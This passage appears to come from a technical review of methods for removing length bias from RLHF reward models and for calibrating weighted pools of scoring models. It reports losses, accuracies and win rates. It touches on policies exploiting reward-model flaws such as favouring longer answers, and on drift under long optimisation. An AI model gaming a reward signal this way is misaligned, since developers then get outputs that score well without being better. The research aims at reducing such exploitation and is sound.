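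Scores from other reward models were less clear. Shen and colleagues graded the Alpaca policies with five reward models, and four scored the debiased policy slightly below the standard one. On the other dataset, they also graded a policy trained only on the bias-only expert. Four of the five reward models, including both debiased ones, gave this policy the highest score. Either the debiased models still favoured length or the bias-only expert had learned something useful besides length, so length and quality were not cleanly separated.

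A later method makes the separation stricter. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, give their weak model nothing but the number of tokens in an answer, so it can't learn about quality except through length. They first train an ordinary reward model $r$, then train the small model $f$ to predict its scores as well as length allows. Finally, the two take turns training, with the losses

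$$L_f=-\big|\rho\big(r,f(\text{length})\big)\big|,\qquad L_r=L_{\text{preference}}+\big|\rho\big(r,f(\text{length})\big)\big|,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch. The small model tries to increase the correlation, while the reward model tries to remove it and still predict human preferences. The fitted curve showed that reward rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, so subtracting a fixed amount per token would overcorrect long answers.

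With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen reward model, overall ranking accuracy hardly changed, from 70.1% to 69.8%. Accuracy fell from 80.7% to 73.6% on pairs where people preferred the longer answer, and rose from 56.9% to 65.7% on pairs where they preferred the shorter one. People preferred the longer answer in 58% of test pairs, so a reward model can look more accurate than it should by relying on length.

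That figure also helps explain why the earlier method needs a weak bias-only expert. When Shen and colleagues varied the size of their experts, the bias-only expert was 56.4% accurate at 560 million parameters and 66.7% accurate at 7.1 billion. Their data came from the same source, so the small expert was about as accurate as a rule that always picks the longer answer. The large one must have learned more than length, and would have taken some of that knowledge away from the main expert.

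Zhao and colleagues used the debiased reward model to choose the best of eight answers. The length-adjusted win rate against the original policy rose from 68.3% to 72.6%, while the average answer shrank from 148 tokens to 125. ODIN, an earlier method that separates length from quality using two scoring layers, reached 71.4%. When the researchers instead used the reward models to relabel preference pairs for DPO, the adjusted win rate rose from 58.6% to 62.2%.

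Neither study compared its method with a larger reward model, and Zhao and colleagues did not run PPO, so their results don't show what would happen under long optimisation. Each method targets one bias that the developers already know about. A reward model without length bias could still overrate every cause that begins with "due to". Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes want longer answers for good reasons, and that removing all correlation with length could then make the reward worse.

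### Calibrating a pool of imperfect models

An ensemble that gives every member an equal say ignores what the developers could learn about each one. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, choose the weights using a small set of examples for which they know the true reward. Their pool can contain both reward models and language models. If $s_i(x,y)$ is model $i$'s score for an output, or the log-probability it assigns to that output, the pool defines the distribution

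$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_i\omega_i\,s_i(x,y)\Big).$$

A sharpened logarithmic opinion pool (SLOP) combines the scores of several models, giving each model a weight $\omega_i$. A larger weight gives a model more influence, zero gives it none, and a negative weight reverses the effect of its scores. One language model writes $n$ candidate answers, all the models score them, and the system picks one using the weighted total. Calibration adjusts the weights by gradient ascent to increase the average true reward of the chosen answers, without training a policy.

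The first experiment used science questions with pictures and two to five answer options. A vision-language model answered 63.4% correctly when sampling its answers. Wang and colleagues paired it with an artificial reward model whose accuracy they could set, and calibrated the weights on 200 questions. The pooled models generally did better than either alone. When the reward model was right less than about 40% of the time, roughly the rate for guessing, calibration gave it a negative weight. A reliably wrong reward model is still informative, but only if there are true-reward data to check it against.

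Calibration can't create independent information, however. Wang and colleagues analyse a question with two possible answers and $m$ equally good models. Each model's log-odds for the correct answer have mean 1 and variance $\sigma^2$, and any two models' log-odds have correlation $\eta$. If these values are jointly normal, the best possible weighting has accuracy

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{m}{\sigma^2\,(1+\eta(m-1))}}\right),$$

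where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma^2=4$, one model is right 69% of the time. Five independent models reach 87%, but five with a correlation of 0.5 reach only 74%, and no number of such models can exceed 76%. A single stronger model with $\sigma^2=1$ reaches 84%. So one good model can beat an unlimited number of weak ones if the weak ones make similar mistakes.

The second experiment compares a pool with a stronger single model, although the pool contains only language models. Four small language models scored up to 200 candidate solutions to each school maths problem in GSM8K. The table shows accuracy on 1,119 problems, averaged over different numbers of candidates. "Best simple selection" is the most successful rule that used one model's score or an unweighted sum of scores.

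| Model writing the solutions | One solution | Pool with equal weights | Best simple selection | Calibrated pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 55.5% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 56.0% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 71.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.3% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

Calibration helped when a weaker model wrote the solutions, but it did no better than equal weights when Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest of the four models, wrote them. A single solution from Phi-3.5-mini was also right more often than the calibrated choice among many solutions from any of the other models. The pool relied heavily on Phi-3.5-mini. When Gemma wrote the solutions, Phi-3.5-mini's weight was 33.9, the next largest was 10.2, and Gemma's own was close to zero.

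Calibration used 200 problems from the same benchmark as the test. Checking candidates takes little effort in mathematics, where a program can compare each one with a stored answer. For open-ended writing, people would have to make 40,000 judgements to assess 200 candidates for each of 200 prompts, although a developer could use fewer candidates.

Choosing among 200 candidates also keeps the KL divergence from the writing model below about 4.3 nats. If the developer instead trained a policy against the pool for a long time, the policy's outputs could drift away from the calibration examples, and the developer would need new true-reward data to check the weights.
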